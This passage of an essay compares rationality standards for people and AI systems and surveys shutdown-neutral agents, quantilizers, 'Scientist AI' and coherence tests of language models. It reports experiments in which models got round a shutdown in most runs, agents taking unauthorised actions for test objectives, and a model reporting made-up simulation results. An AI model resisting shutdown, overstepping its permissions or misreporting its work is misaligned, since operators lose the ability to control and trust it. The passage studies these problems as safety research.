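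A system is more committed to a goal when fewer changes in its circumstances would make it give up that goal. Somebody who eats meat only when starving on a desert island is more committed to veganism than somebody who also eats it whenever a restaurant offers nothing else. But this test doesn't rank a vegan who gives in only to hunger against one who gives in only to politeness.

Language models have some commitments by this test. GPT-4, unlike GPT-3, kept to its answer of 6. Many image generators did worse. When asked for a room with no elephant, they drew one, and when users pointed this out, they often apologised and drew another. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that current language models have genuine but limited commitments to rational norms, and that their limits are unlike human ones. On this account, dogs have commitments too, though weak ones, because some resist a good deal of temptation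 to take food from the table. If he is right, the capacity to follow norms comes in degrees and isn't unique to people.

The exchange about 3 + 3 is thin evidence for this. GPT-4's training may just have made it more likely to defend sums, and only testing it under many different kinds of pressure could show more than that. The test may also detect only persistent and skilful pursuit of a goal, rather than a commitment. An addict who finds a new dealer whenever the old one disappears adapts very well to changing limits, yet he may think he ought to stop. This limitation would be a serious problem for a theory of moral responsibility, but less of one for instrumental rationality, which is largely a matter of pursuing goals skilfully.

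Fleig-Goldstein also shows how the same violation can deserve different responses. Suppose a driver misses a change in the speed limit. If another car was overtaking her dangerously just then, a police officer might excuse her. If she was upset about work, she deserves a ticket. If she was drunk, and then does it twice more, she should lose her licence. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the right response depends mainly on whether the driver could reasonably overcome whatever caused the failure. People have little experience of sorting AI systems' failures this way. Language models tend to lose track of information in the middle of a long conversation, and somebody has to decide whether that is an excuse. But a driverless car and a human driver who miss the same sign have broken the same norm, the speed limit, even though their excuses differ.

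### One traveller and many copies

If the traveller says on Monday that her flight will probably be late and on Tuesday that it probably won't, although she has heard nothing new, she looks irrational. If she says it will be late and her brother says it won't, they merely disagree. Suppose one copy of a model tells her the flight will probably be late, and another copy tells her brother it probably won't. Has one agent contradicted itself, or have two agents disagreed? If there is no answer, it is hard to see how anyone could demand the same consistency from software as from a person.

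Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, doubts that the demand for consistency over time depends on a person being one continuing agent. He describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who believes one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, with no new evidence. He compares Frank to a conference where different physicists hold the same range of views. Most people would call Frank irrational but the conference normal. Hedden agrees that Frank is irrational, but denies that this is because his opinions all belong to one person. On his view, the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence. If they had the same evidence, they ought to agree, just as Frank ought to stick to one view while his evidence stays the same.

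On this account, what a person ought to believe now depends only on her present state of mind, including whatever she remembers. Her beliefs about what she thought yesterday play the same role as her beliefs about what other people think. This conflicts with a widely accepted rule called conditionalization. If somebody learns E and nothing more, the rule requires that

new probability of H = old probability of H given E

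Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 60% chance of a delay if it snows. If she then learns only that it is snowing, her probability for a delay should become 60%.

Hedden objects that applying this rule requires first knowing whose old probability counts. In his example, a teletransporter in New York destroys a woman's body and creates two exact duplicates of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman, but they don't have to settle this to know that each duplicate should believe what her present evidence supports.

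Engineers often copy software. On Hedden's view, copies of a model with the same training and the same messages should assign the same probability to a delay, while a copy whose user has mentioned snow should assign a higher one. These judgments don't depend on whether the copies are one agent. If he is right about people, copying creates no special problem for judging what software believes.

But Hedden's view requires that a body of evidence never allow two reasonable opinions, and physicists may doubt that. His paper covers only belief. In his book *Reasons without Persons*, he applies the idea to rational evaluation in general, which is harder to accept for plans. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one norm spans time, the norm of filling in the details of a partial plan. If the traveller decides in January to visit Cancún in the spring and never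 chooses a date, she has gone wrong, even though she may never have been inconsistent at any one moment. Podgorski (2016) takes the opposite view to Hedden's, that all norms of rationality apply to processes over time.

Derek Parfit (1982) had already questioned how much the unity of a life matters in *Personal Identity and Rationality*. He held that being the same person over time consists only in certain other facts, and argued that, if so, the traditional ideal of prudence is indefensible. Philosophers therefore disagree about what unit to assess when judging a person's rationality, and a contrast between humans and software is open to dispute if it assumes that each human is a single continuing person.

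When copies of an AI system pursue goals, the task seems a sensible guide to which of their choices should be consistent with one another. If one copy plans a whole trip, it shouldn't book the flight for one week and the hotel for the next. A company whose copies spend the same travel budget has reason to want consistency across all of them. Two copies that book for unrelated customers don't need to make matching choices.

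It can be hard to tell which agent did what in an AI system. Chai and Railton point out that AI systems may use several agents in a single process, that engineers continually update and replace these systems, and that the program driving a car may run partly in a distant data centre. They also say that chatbots lack a unified self. But corporations lack one too, and the law still lets them own property and fines them. If one desk at an airline sells a refundable ticket and another refuses the refund, the passenger can fairly accuse the airline of contradicting itself.

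A company or an experimenter can also tell a model to act as a cautious banker in one conversation and a daring investor in another. The role changes the model's preferences, so its choices will differ, just as a human financial adviser recommends different things to cautious and daring clients. But an adviser who tells one client that a share has a 20% chance of falling and another that the chance is 60%, on the same evidence, has misled at least one of them. It seems reasonable to expect a model, too, to give the same probabilities in every role when the evidence is the same, unless the user has asked it for fiction.

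### Standards based on how people reason

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues that the standards for humans and machines also differ in their source. When researchers call a machine rational, the paper argues, they are comparing it with how people actually reason, so a description of human reasoning becomes the norm for machines. Researchers use this benchmark because people find unpredictable machines frightening and need to understand a machine's reasoning to work with it. Human reasoning is also the only widely accepted example of rationality that researchers can copy. But people often reason worse than they should, so a machine that reasons as people do will also fall short of the norms for people.

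If so, the reversal over the bag fee, which counts against the traveller, would count in the software's favour. Hardly any customer would agree. She wants to understand the software, but a program that points out that both fares come to $310 is easier to understand than one that is misled by the same display as she is. The paper also appeals to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about robots that are almost human, though it acknowledges in a footnote that the evidence for this is inconsistent.

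The paper's argument works better for machines meant to resemble people. An airline that tests its website on simulated customers, for example, needs customers who can fall for a misleading display. The paper makes an exception for pocket calculators, which only have to give the right answer, and for projects that aim at a mathematically ideal agent. Even among machines, then, the standard depends on what people want from them.

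The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives another reason to expect different standards. He judges heuristics, which are simple rules for deciding quickly, by how well they work in a particular environment and not by whether they obey logic or probability theory. The rule "buy the first fare under $320" saves time and costs little on a route where most fares lie between $300 and $340, but it could easily waste $100 on a route where most fares are about $200. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* reports a complaint much like the one about resource rationality, that researchers can always invent another heuristic to fit awkward behaviour, but how well a given rule works still depends on where it is used.

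People and software can face different environments on the same website. One traveller who follows the $320 rule has almost no effect on the price. If a thousand copies of a program follow it at the same moment, they may buy up all the cheap seats and leave most of their users without a seat. But a thousand people who followed the rule at the same moment would have the same problem.

Fleig-Goldstein treats rationality as a relation between a strategy, a goal, an environment and the constraints on the system. Defenders of a common norm can argue that most of the supposed differences between humans and AI systems fit within these four terms. An observer can fill in the terms for the traveller and the software, and reach different verdicts by the same method. Assigned goals belong under "goal", a thousand simultaneous buyers under "environment", and a short memory under "constraints".

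This reply makes the common norm very general. Everyone can agree that drivers should go at a safe speed, and a country can still set a lower limit for lorries than for cars. Whether lorries and cars then have "the same norm" depends mostly on how abstractly one describes it. It is more useful to ask what justifies the lower limit. Lorries take longer to stop, so any car that took as long would need the same limit. People who want separate norms for humans and AI systems need a difference that doesn't reduce to a property like stopping distance. The strongest candidate is the capacity to follow norms at all, but even that seems to come in degrees.

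### When unequal standards are fair

Chai and Railton think that agency comes in degrees. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. Systems differ in which of these capacities they have and to what degree. A sponge larva can swim towards light and dodge threats but can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start up when it detects dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, so long as people keep its limits in mind.

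With a profile of this kind, an observer can apply norms one at a time. They can reasonably criticise a system for a bad plan if it can plan, and for repeating an error if it can learn. A language model that can't retain anything between conversations may be open to the first criticism but not the second.

Chai and Railton also argue that AI agents will need ethical, epistemic and legal norms for essentially the same reasons as people. Any agent with goals needs some freedom, security and resources, and one dominant "super-intelligence" would threaten other AI agents as well as humans. This argument assumes that the agents' goals are separate and can conflict. A thousand copies of one agent with exactly the same goal might not need protection from one another, though they might still be a threat to people.

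In a debate over when it is fair to ask more of machines than of people, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. People often can't say accurately how they reached a decision, and the reasons they give are often rationalisations. They argued that if society accepts human decisions despite this, it has no grounds to demand more of AI systems that are at least as transparent.

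Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that humans and AI systems are equally transparent, but thinks that what remains hidden is more dangerous in AI. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are similar in everyone. People will duck or block a bat swung at their eyes, for example, even though nobody fully understands how the brain produces the movement. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. Hill says people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas AI may be racist in new ways that are better hidden. If new kinds of humans appeared who were as varied and fast-changing as AI systems, and perhaps as indifferent to human concerns, he thinks nobody should entrust decisions to them either. The stricter standard therefore depends on how stable, uniform and safe a decision-maker's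 hidden processes are, rather than on whether it is human.

Hill's principle is more convincing than his evidence. He relies partly on predictions that an AI system might destroy humanity to make paper clips, and he treats human decision-making as safe despite its history. A model version that engineers have stopped changing may also be more stable than a person, who gets tired and bored. If so, the stricter standard should be relaxed for that model under his own test.

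His argument also concerns how much evidence people should ask for before they trust a decision-maker, which is different from what makes a decision rational. An employer may check every booking a new travel agent makes in her first month but not those of an experienced colleague, although both should book the right date. If the employer replaces the new agent with software, it is sensible to check its bookings too, perhaps for longer, because its mistakes may be stranger and every copy may repeat them. After a year without a strange mistake, the employer would have much less reason to keep checking.

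## The case for treating the standard as a design choice

Nobody chose how goal-directed people are. An employer can supervise or dismiss a travel agent who chases commissions too eagerly, but evolution and upbringing shaped what she wants before he hired her. Developers have much more say over AI systems, and can influence how hard a system pursues a goal, which outcomes it has preferences about, and whether it has goals at all. Some researchers therefore think developers should ask which kind of goal-directedness serves people, whether or not it is ideally rational.

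Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls this approach constructive decision theory. It studies how people want artificial agents to behave and how to build agents that behave that way, which distinguishes it from descriptive and normative decision theory. On this approach, the axioms of expected utility are more like settings that engineers can change. For each condition that helps to produce a dangerous agent, Thornley asks whether engineers could train a useful system to violate it, and whether violating it would make the system easier to shut down.

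### No preference about shutdown

Thornley wants a capable system that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard because a system can achieve most goals better if it keeps running. Suppose a travel company's software expects to make six bookings by noon and twelve by evening. If it prefers more bookings, it has a reason to stop the company from shutting it down at noon. Thornley also proves that, under certain conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

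Making the software indifferent between the two outcomes wouldn't help for long, since one extra booking on either side would tip the balance. Thornley suggests using preferential gaps instead. The software would have preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, and none between outcomes with different ones:

| First outcome | Second outcome | Which the software prefers |
|---|---|---|
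| Noon shutdown, 6 bookings | Noon shutdown, 4 bookings | The first |
| Evening shutdown, 12 bookings | Evening shutdown, 9 bookings | The first |
| Noon shutdown, 6 bookings | Evening shutdown, 12 bookings | Neither |
| Noon shutdown, 7 bookings | Evening shutdown, 12 bookings | Neither |

Thornley then assumes that a competent agent won't pay to make one outcome likelier than another if it has no preference between them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company will shut the software down at noon. By giving up one booking, the software could block the button and cut that chance to 10%. Its expected number of bookings would be

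allow shutdown: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 12 = 6.6

block the button: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.4

Software that maximises expected bookings would block the button. Thornley's agent compares blocking the button with leaving it alone, separately for each shutdown time. Leaving it alone yields six bookings rather than five if shutdown comes at noon, and twelve rather than eleven if it comes in the evening, so the agent leaves it alone. It doesn't choose at random, because both options leave some chance of each shutdown time.

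This argument works only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the software and no other benefit. If the cheapest server happens to be one that the company can't switch off, the software may move there and resist shutdown by accident. Surviving an attempted shutdown might also be evidence that the software is more powerful than it had estimated and can expect more bookings, in which case neither option is better for both shutdown times. Thornley predicts that such cases will cause little trouble in practice, but the proof does not show this.

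Philosophers might still object to how such an agent avoids money pumps, but Thornley can leave that dispute open because he only needs agents that can make a plan and stick to it. A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a forum post that defends his proposal, had the more practical worry that the agent might settle on one state of the button and then stop its operators from changing it. The comparison above would rule this out if the agent had to give up anything it values to stop them, but the worry remains where it would give up nothing.

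### What neutrality costs

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train these preferences. The agent plays the same game many times and gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length for it. It can't remember which lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to choose the length at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines later experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in this way to collect coins in small grids. An agent could make the game longer by moving onto a button. The researchers used two scores:

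neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins expected in a game of length l ÷ the most anyone could expect at that length)

Here P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l, and the sums run over the possible lengths. With two lengths, neutrality has a maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each half the time, and falls to about 0.47 if the agent chooses one 90% of the time. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

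Thorstad objects that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score while collecting far fewer coins than it could. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten. An agent that chooses each game half the time and collects every coin in it has a usefulness of 1 but averages 5.5 coins, while an agent that always chose the long game would get ten. If the long game offered a hundred coins, the averages would be 50.5 and 100, and the first agent's usefulness would still be 1. Thorstad compares this to a man who reasons that he would rather not have paid his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and who forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

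Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax". The loss would be smaller for software that can rarely influence when it stops, since neutrality would hardly affect which fares it booked. But if a lapsed hosting account counts as a shutdown, the software wouldn't spend a dollar to renew it, even with a hundred customers waiting.

He suggests that conditional preferences might avoid the tax. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but prefers to drop them once he asks. Similarly, software might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing could do harm, so software that preferred to avoid harm would have a second reason to stop.

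There is some evidence that telling models to allow shutdown reduces their resistance to it. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply, or why, eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

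These were 2025 models doing a harmless task, so the results are weak evidence about how a system with a strong reason to continue would behave. Thorstad and Thornley disagree mainly about how much to rely on training systems to care what people want. If that training works, there is no need to accept neutrality's drawbacks. Thornley means neutrality as protection in case the training fails, and he thinks it will be easier to train than respect for human wishes because it is a much simpler condition.

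### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another kind of restraint, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Like Stuart Russell, she starts from the difficulty of stating an objective completely. For example, a system whose only objective is to make money on the stock market might not take into account whether it causes a crash. The harder a system searches for the highest score, the more likely it is to find an option that scores well because of something the designers left out.

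Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take and their probabilities. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by the original probabilities. It is a more exact version of Herbert Simon's satisficing.

Suppose a human travel agent is equally likely to book a trip in any of a thousand ways, one of which is the cheapest because it uses a stolen discount code. The agent uses the code once in a thousand bookings. Software that only minimises the price uses it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the cheapest hundred ways, so it uses the code once in a hundred bookings, ten times as often as the human.

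It can't do worse than that. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, and it divides each of their probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. For any action a, therefore,

probability that the quantilizer takes a ≤ (probability that the human takes a) ÷ q

The same limit applies to expected harm, as long as no action has negative harm. If a human's bookings cause $2 of harm on average that the utility function leaves out, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $20 on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most $200. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe, whereas searching hard for the highest-scoring apple might turn up only bad ones.

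The limit is much weaker over a series of choices. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and a human has a one in a hundred chance of taking each, independently of the others. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might take each step one time in ten, so its chance of carrying out the whole plan would be one in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the human. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

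Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In each, the score the systems tried to raise differed from what the experimenter wanted. In pinball, for example, a system could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three tasks, systems trained only to raise the score did so at the expense of the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat simple imitation of human players only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. This is modest support for a method that is meant to improve on human behaviour as well as limit the danger.

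Carey also proved that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score may overstate an action's value but understates it by no more than a fixed amount. If the score may badly understate an action's value, pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee.

A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, says that sampling several actions and taking the best is simpler and almost as good. Taking the best of ten has the same tenfold limit, since an action can be chosen only if it is among the ten. The comment also notes that developers already penalise language models during training for straying too far from an earlier version of themselves. However, a reply to readers in Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

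Forethought's own proposal, risk-averse AI, keeps expected utility but changes the utility function so that each extra unit of a resource adds less utility than the last. If a system's utility is the square root of its money, $100 for certain has a utility of 10, while a 5% chance of $10,000 has an expected utility of 0.05 × 100 = 5. The system would take the $100, although the gamble is worth $500 on average. It might likewise prefer a modest, certain reward to a small chance of seizing much more. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and seeks agents with no utility function.

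A quantilizer is designed to score lower than it could on the utility function its designers wrote down, but it may do better than a maximiser on everything they care about, including what they forgot to write down. Designers can therefore follow expected utility theory themselves when they build a system that doesn't. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality allows for this, because it ranks programs by the designer's utility function. The fourth position may then be an application of the second, with the designer as the agent whose rationality is in question.

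### Systems without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose systems that don't pursue goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could tell a traveller how likely they are to miss a connection, but it wouldn't book a different flight.

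They suggest three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping to build more advanced AI safely. To check another system's action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it would cause harm, and block it if the risk was too high. If an operator accepts a risk of one in ten thousand and the estimate is one in a thousand, the action doesn't go ahead.

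A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election may discourage her supporters. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also fix its training objective in advance, so that it couldn't score better by changing the world. They expect more computing power to make the system safer and more accurate, because it would bring the system closer to the single best solution to its training problem.

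This is a research plan, and nobody yet knows whether a very capable system built this way would stay free of goals. Safety also depends on what people do with the system's answers. If a company asks which action would make the most money and automatically carries out the answer, the company and the system together behave much like an agent.

The proposal shows that designers can separate two parts of rationality. They would hold a Scientist AI's beliefs strictly to the rules of probability, but there would be little point in asking whether it chose good means to its ends.

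### Which kinds of coherence to keep

There are also good reasons to make software more coherent. If a customer knows her software always takes the cheaper of two otherwise equal fares, she can tell what it will do with fares she has never seen. If its choice depends on how the website displays the bag fee, she has to test it on every display. The same applies to anyone inspecting a system before its release. One proposal is to penalise language models for inconsistent choices during training.

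But predictable behaviour is not always safe. Software that consistently maximises bookings will predictably resist shutdown. Coherence makes a system's goals easier to infer from its behaviour, but it also makes the system better at achieving them. It is therefore desirable only if the goals are acceptable or the system has suitable limits.

Thornley's proposal also requires considerable coherence. His agent has incomplete preferences, but he wants them to be transitive, and he wants the agent to consistently refuse to give anything up to influence its shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a reason to give up completeness, and adds utilities that break the continuity axiom, so that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. A developer who accepts these arguments could still train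 the same software to ignore differences in how a website displays a price.

Some designs give up one kind of predictability to get another. Nobody can predict which of the hundred cheapest bookings a quantilizer will pick, but its designers can limit how often it picks a bad one.

### Whether developers are free to choose

A developer may know how to build a restrained system and still not build it. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading companies are increasingly trying to build general-purpose agents, and warn that competitive pressure may make developers less careful. Thornley worries that if researchers find a way to make agents that are easy to shut down but not very useful, developers may instead choose agents that are useful but not easy to shut down. Katja Grace's argument about coherence also suggests that systems that waste less could push out their rivals.

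This objection is a strong reason to doubt that developers will build restrained systems, but only a weak reason not to recommend that they do. It also affects some proposals more than others. A Scientist AI can't compete for customers who want their flights booked. A quantilizer does slightly worse on nearly every choice, which could be a serious disadvantage in a business where the cheapest fare wins. Neutrality about shutdown might cost a booking company very little, and a customer would probably pay something for software that reliably stops when she tells it to. Where customers don't care, or where the harm falls on other people, developers would need a law or an agreement to keep less careful rivals from gaining an advantage.

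### Limits on how people pursue goals

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions to pursue test objectives. Instrumental rationality alone does not rule this out. If an agent's only goal is a high score, and the surest way to get one is to break into somebody else's computer, then breaking in is a suitable means. The agent would have a reason to hold back if it expected its developers to notice and stop it, but not if it expected to get away with it.

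Tardif, Beaudoin and Peterson (2026), in *Explaining Why Instrumental Rationality is Insufficient for Ethical Behavior*, argue that maximising expected utility isn't enough to make a machine ethical, and that designers also need to give it epistemic rationality, which concerns how an agent forms its beliefs. Epistemic rationality would help an agent that had misunderstood its instructions, but an agent that knew the limits on its behaviour and had no goal of respecting them would presumably act as it did before.

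Defenders of a single standard can answer that developers should make respecting the limits one of the agent's goals, so that an agent that breaks them fails by its own standard. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide which limits to include and how much weight to give them. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully specify the difference between right and wrong conduct, just as lawmakers struggle to write laws without loopholes.

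Society limits how people pursue their goals as well. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on people being only partly goal-directed. It is good to make money, for example, but not by fraud. A travel agent mustn't guess an airline's password to find her client a cheaper seat. If the client has promised to be at her sister's wedding, she should go even if a $100 fare to Cancún comes up for the same weekend. A president may want to stay in office, but he mustn't rig the count, and he has to leave if he loses.

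The proposed designs resemble some human roles. A hospital may tell a junior doctor to choose among the treatments that experienced doctors commonly use, much as a quantilizer chooses among ordinary actions. An expert witness gives the court a probability and leaves the verdict to the jury, as a Scientist AI would leave decisions to its users. To this extent, people and AI systems differ only in degree.

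However, most human duties limit what people do, not what they want. The president can still wish he had won. Thornley would remove the AI's preference itself, and hardly anyone would ask people to have no preference about when they die. Judges come closer, because they are supposed to have no stake in which side wins, but a judge who does have one can step aside, and she only has to be neutral in court. People also agree to many of their duties, by making a promise or taking a job, and can argue that a rule is unfair. Developers set software's limits before it runs and can change them in every copy at once. This makes a bad limit easier to correct than a bad habit in a thousand travel agents, but one careless update could also remove a good limit from every copy.

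## How people and language models do on the same tests of rational choice

Developers who want software to be consistent only in some respects need a way to measure consistency. Several tests do this without a list of correct answers. Researchers ask a person or a language model related questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Many studies of language models test no people, and either compare their results with earlier human experiments or make no comparison.

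### Betting against stated probabilities

The traveller whose chances of a late and a punctual flight added up to 120% was making an obvious mistake, but mistakes are harder to spot with a dozen overlapping events. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that an agent's stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets at those odds guarantees it a loss. A researcher can therefore test for coherence by looking for the best possible set of bets against the agent, without waiting to see which events happen.

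Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the profit from those bets as a score:

guaranteed profit = max over bets b of min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to event i, and bᵢ is the amount bet on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The limit on the total amount bet keeps the profit finite.

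In one case, a model gave probabilities for a stock's return on the next day, measured in units of its recent variability. It put the chance of a return between −1 and 0 at 40%, between 0 and 1 at 38.33%, and between −1 and 1 at 81.67%. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 78.33%. Suppose a bettor trades at prices set by these probabilities, buying a third of a $1 bet on each of the two narrow ranges and selling a third of a $1 bet on the wide one. She pays about 26.1 cents and receives about 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel out whatever the stock does, so she keeps 1.1 cents. This number also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence, since the smallest correction would move each by 1.1 percentage points.

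Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about fourteen ranges like these for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They asked each question in a separate conversation. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar bet against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The models' accuracy varied much less. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent but very inaccurate.

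GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer 95% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, so its inconsistencies weren't mainly due to chance. Irrelevant remarks from the user mattered more than chance. The model's incoherence rose most when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, but even mentioning that morning's coffee raised it. When the researchers asked about all fourteen ranges in one message, the incoherence almost disappeared.

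Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast using questions about future events, such as how well critics would rate a film. They checked whether each model gave the same probability to two descriptions of one event, whether its probabilities for all the alternatives added up to one, and whether it ever gave a broader event a lower probability than a narrower one. When they asked each question in a separate chat, nearly every model failed more than half the scenarios of nearly every type. When they asked the questions within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 failed about 3%. They infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't carry one set of beliefs from chat to chat.

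They also tested how well models revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from the results of up to six experiments, and the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities after each. Models that answered without reasoning finally gave the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did. With reasoning, one version of Gemma 4 matched the ideal. In a harder version of the task with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. It came close to the ideal once it could run code.

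*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a 2024 manuscript by Simon Goldstein, argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Even if this is right, language models might still come very close to perfect coherence. A guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar for someone betting against them is hardly a serious weakness, and people aren't ideally rational either.

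### Checking purchases against a budget

Preferences need a different test, because nobody can look up what an agent ought to want. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to check a list of purchases for consistency. Suppose a traveller has $5 a day to spend on sandwiches and coffee at an airport where the prices change overnight. Bundle A is one sandwich and two coffees, and bundle B is two sandwiches and one coffee.

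| Day | Price of a sandwich | Price of a coffee | Cost of A | Cost of B | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | $5 | $4 | A |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | $4 | $5 | B |

A shopper who buys basket A of food and drink on Monday, when she could have bought basket B and kept a dollar, apparently prefers A. If on Tuesday she buys B when she could have bought A and kept a dollar, she apparently prefers B. No single set of preferences explains both purchases if more food and drink is always better for her.

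The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out conflicts like this one. If an agent's purchases show, directly or through a chain of other purchases, that it likes one bundle at least as much as another, it must never buy the second when the first would have cost less. Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains them all. The traveller would have passed if she had bought one sandwich and three coffees on Tuesday, because that bundle would have cost $7 on Monday, more than she could afford.

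This test avoids Rohin Shah's objection that every behaviour maximises some utility function. The utility function can depend only on the sandwiches and coffees, so it can't reward whatever the traveller did. But the same restriction means she can fail the test even though her purchases make sense, for example if she was tired on Monday and hungry on Tuesday.

Economists measure how serious the conflicts are with the critical cost efficiency index. They count an apparent preference only if the rejected bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent, and then find the largest e at which the conflicts disappear. An agent with no conflicts scores 1. In the example, the rejected bundle cost four-fifths of what the traveller spent both times, so her index is 0.8. This can be interpreted as her wasting up to a fifth of her money, although some economists question this kind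 of interpretation.

The economist Isaiah Andrews reports in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong applied this test to GPT-3.5 in 2023. They gave the model budgets to divide in choices about risk, time, food, and sharing with others. Its average score was above 0.997 in every area, higher than the scores of human subjects in comparable experiments.

This is an impressive result for such an early model, but the test was fairly easy. Each choice involved only two goods, and there were few budgets. A program that always spent half its money on each good would score 1, because its choices would maximize a simple utility function (the amount of one good times the amount of the other). GPT-3.5's choices were more consistent than people's, but it may not have thought about them more carefully.

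In 2025 Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper found incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences in language models, and showed that bettors and dealers could exploit these inconsistencies. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with experiments designed for people. The models' choices were generally transitive, and only versions trained to chat or follow instructions violated transitivity. That training may have made the models less consistent, though the paper tested only one company's systems.

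### What reasoning changes

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested several families of models on the four axioms of expected utility in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), scoring each model by the proportion of its decisions that satisfied them. Models that reasoned before answering did consistently better. The researchers thought the others were too inconsistent for economic experiments and left them out of most of the later analysis.

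They then compared the reasoning models, mainly a small one called Qwen3-4B, with what earlier studies had found in people. When Qwen3-4B chose between a sure payment and a gamble, it almost always took whichever was worth more on average. For example, this rule favours a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. People often distort the probabilities in such choices and dislike losing an amount more than they like winning it, but Qwen3-4B showed little sign of either tendency.

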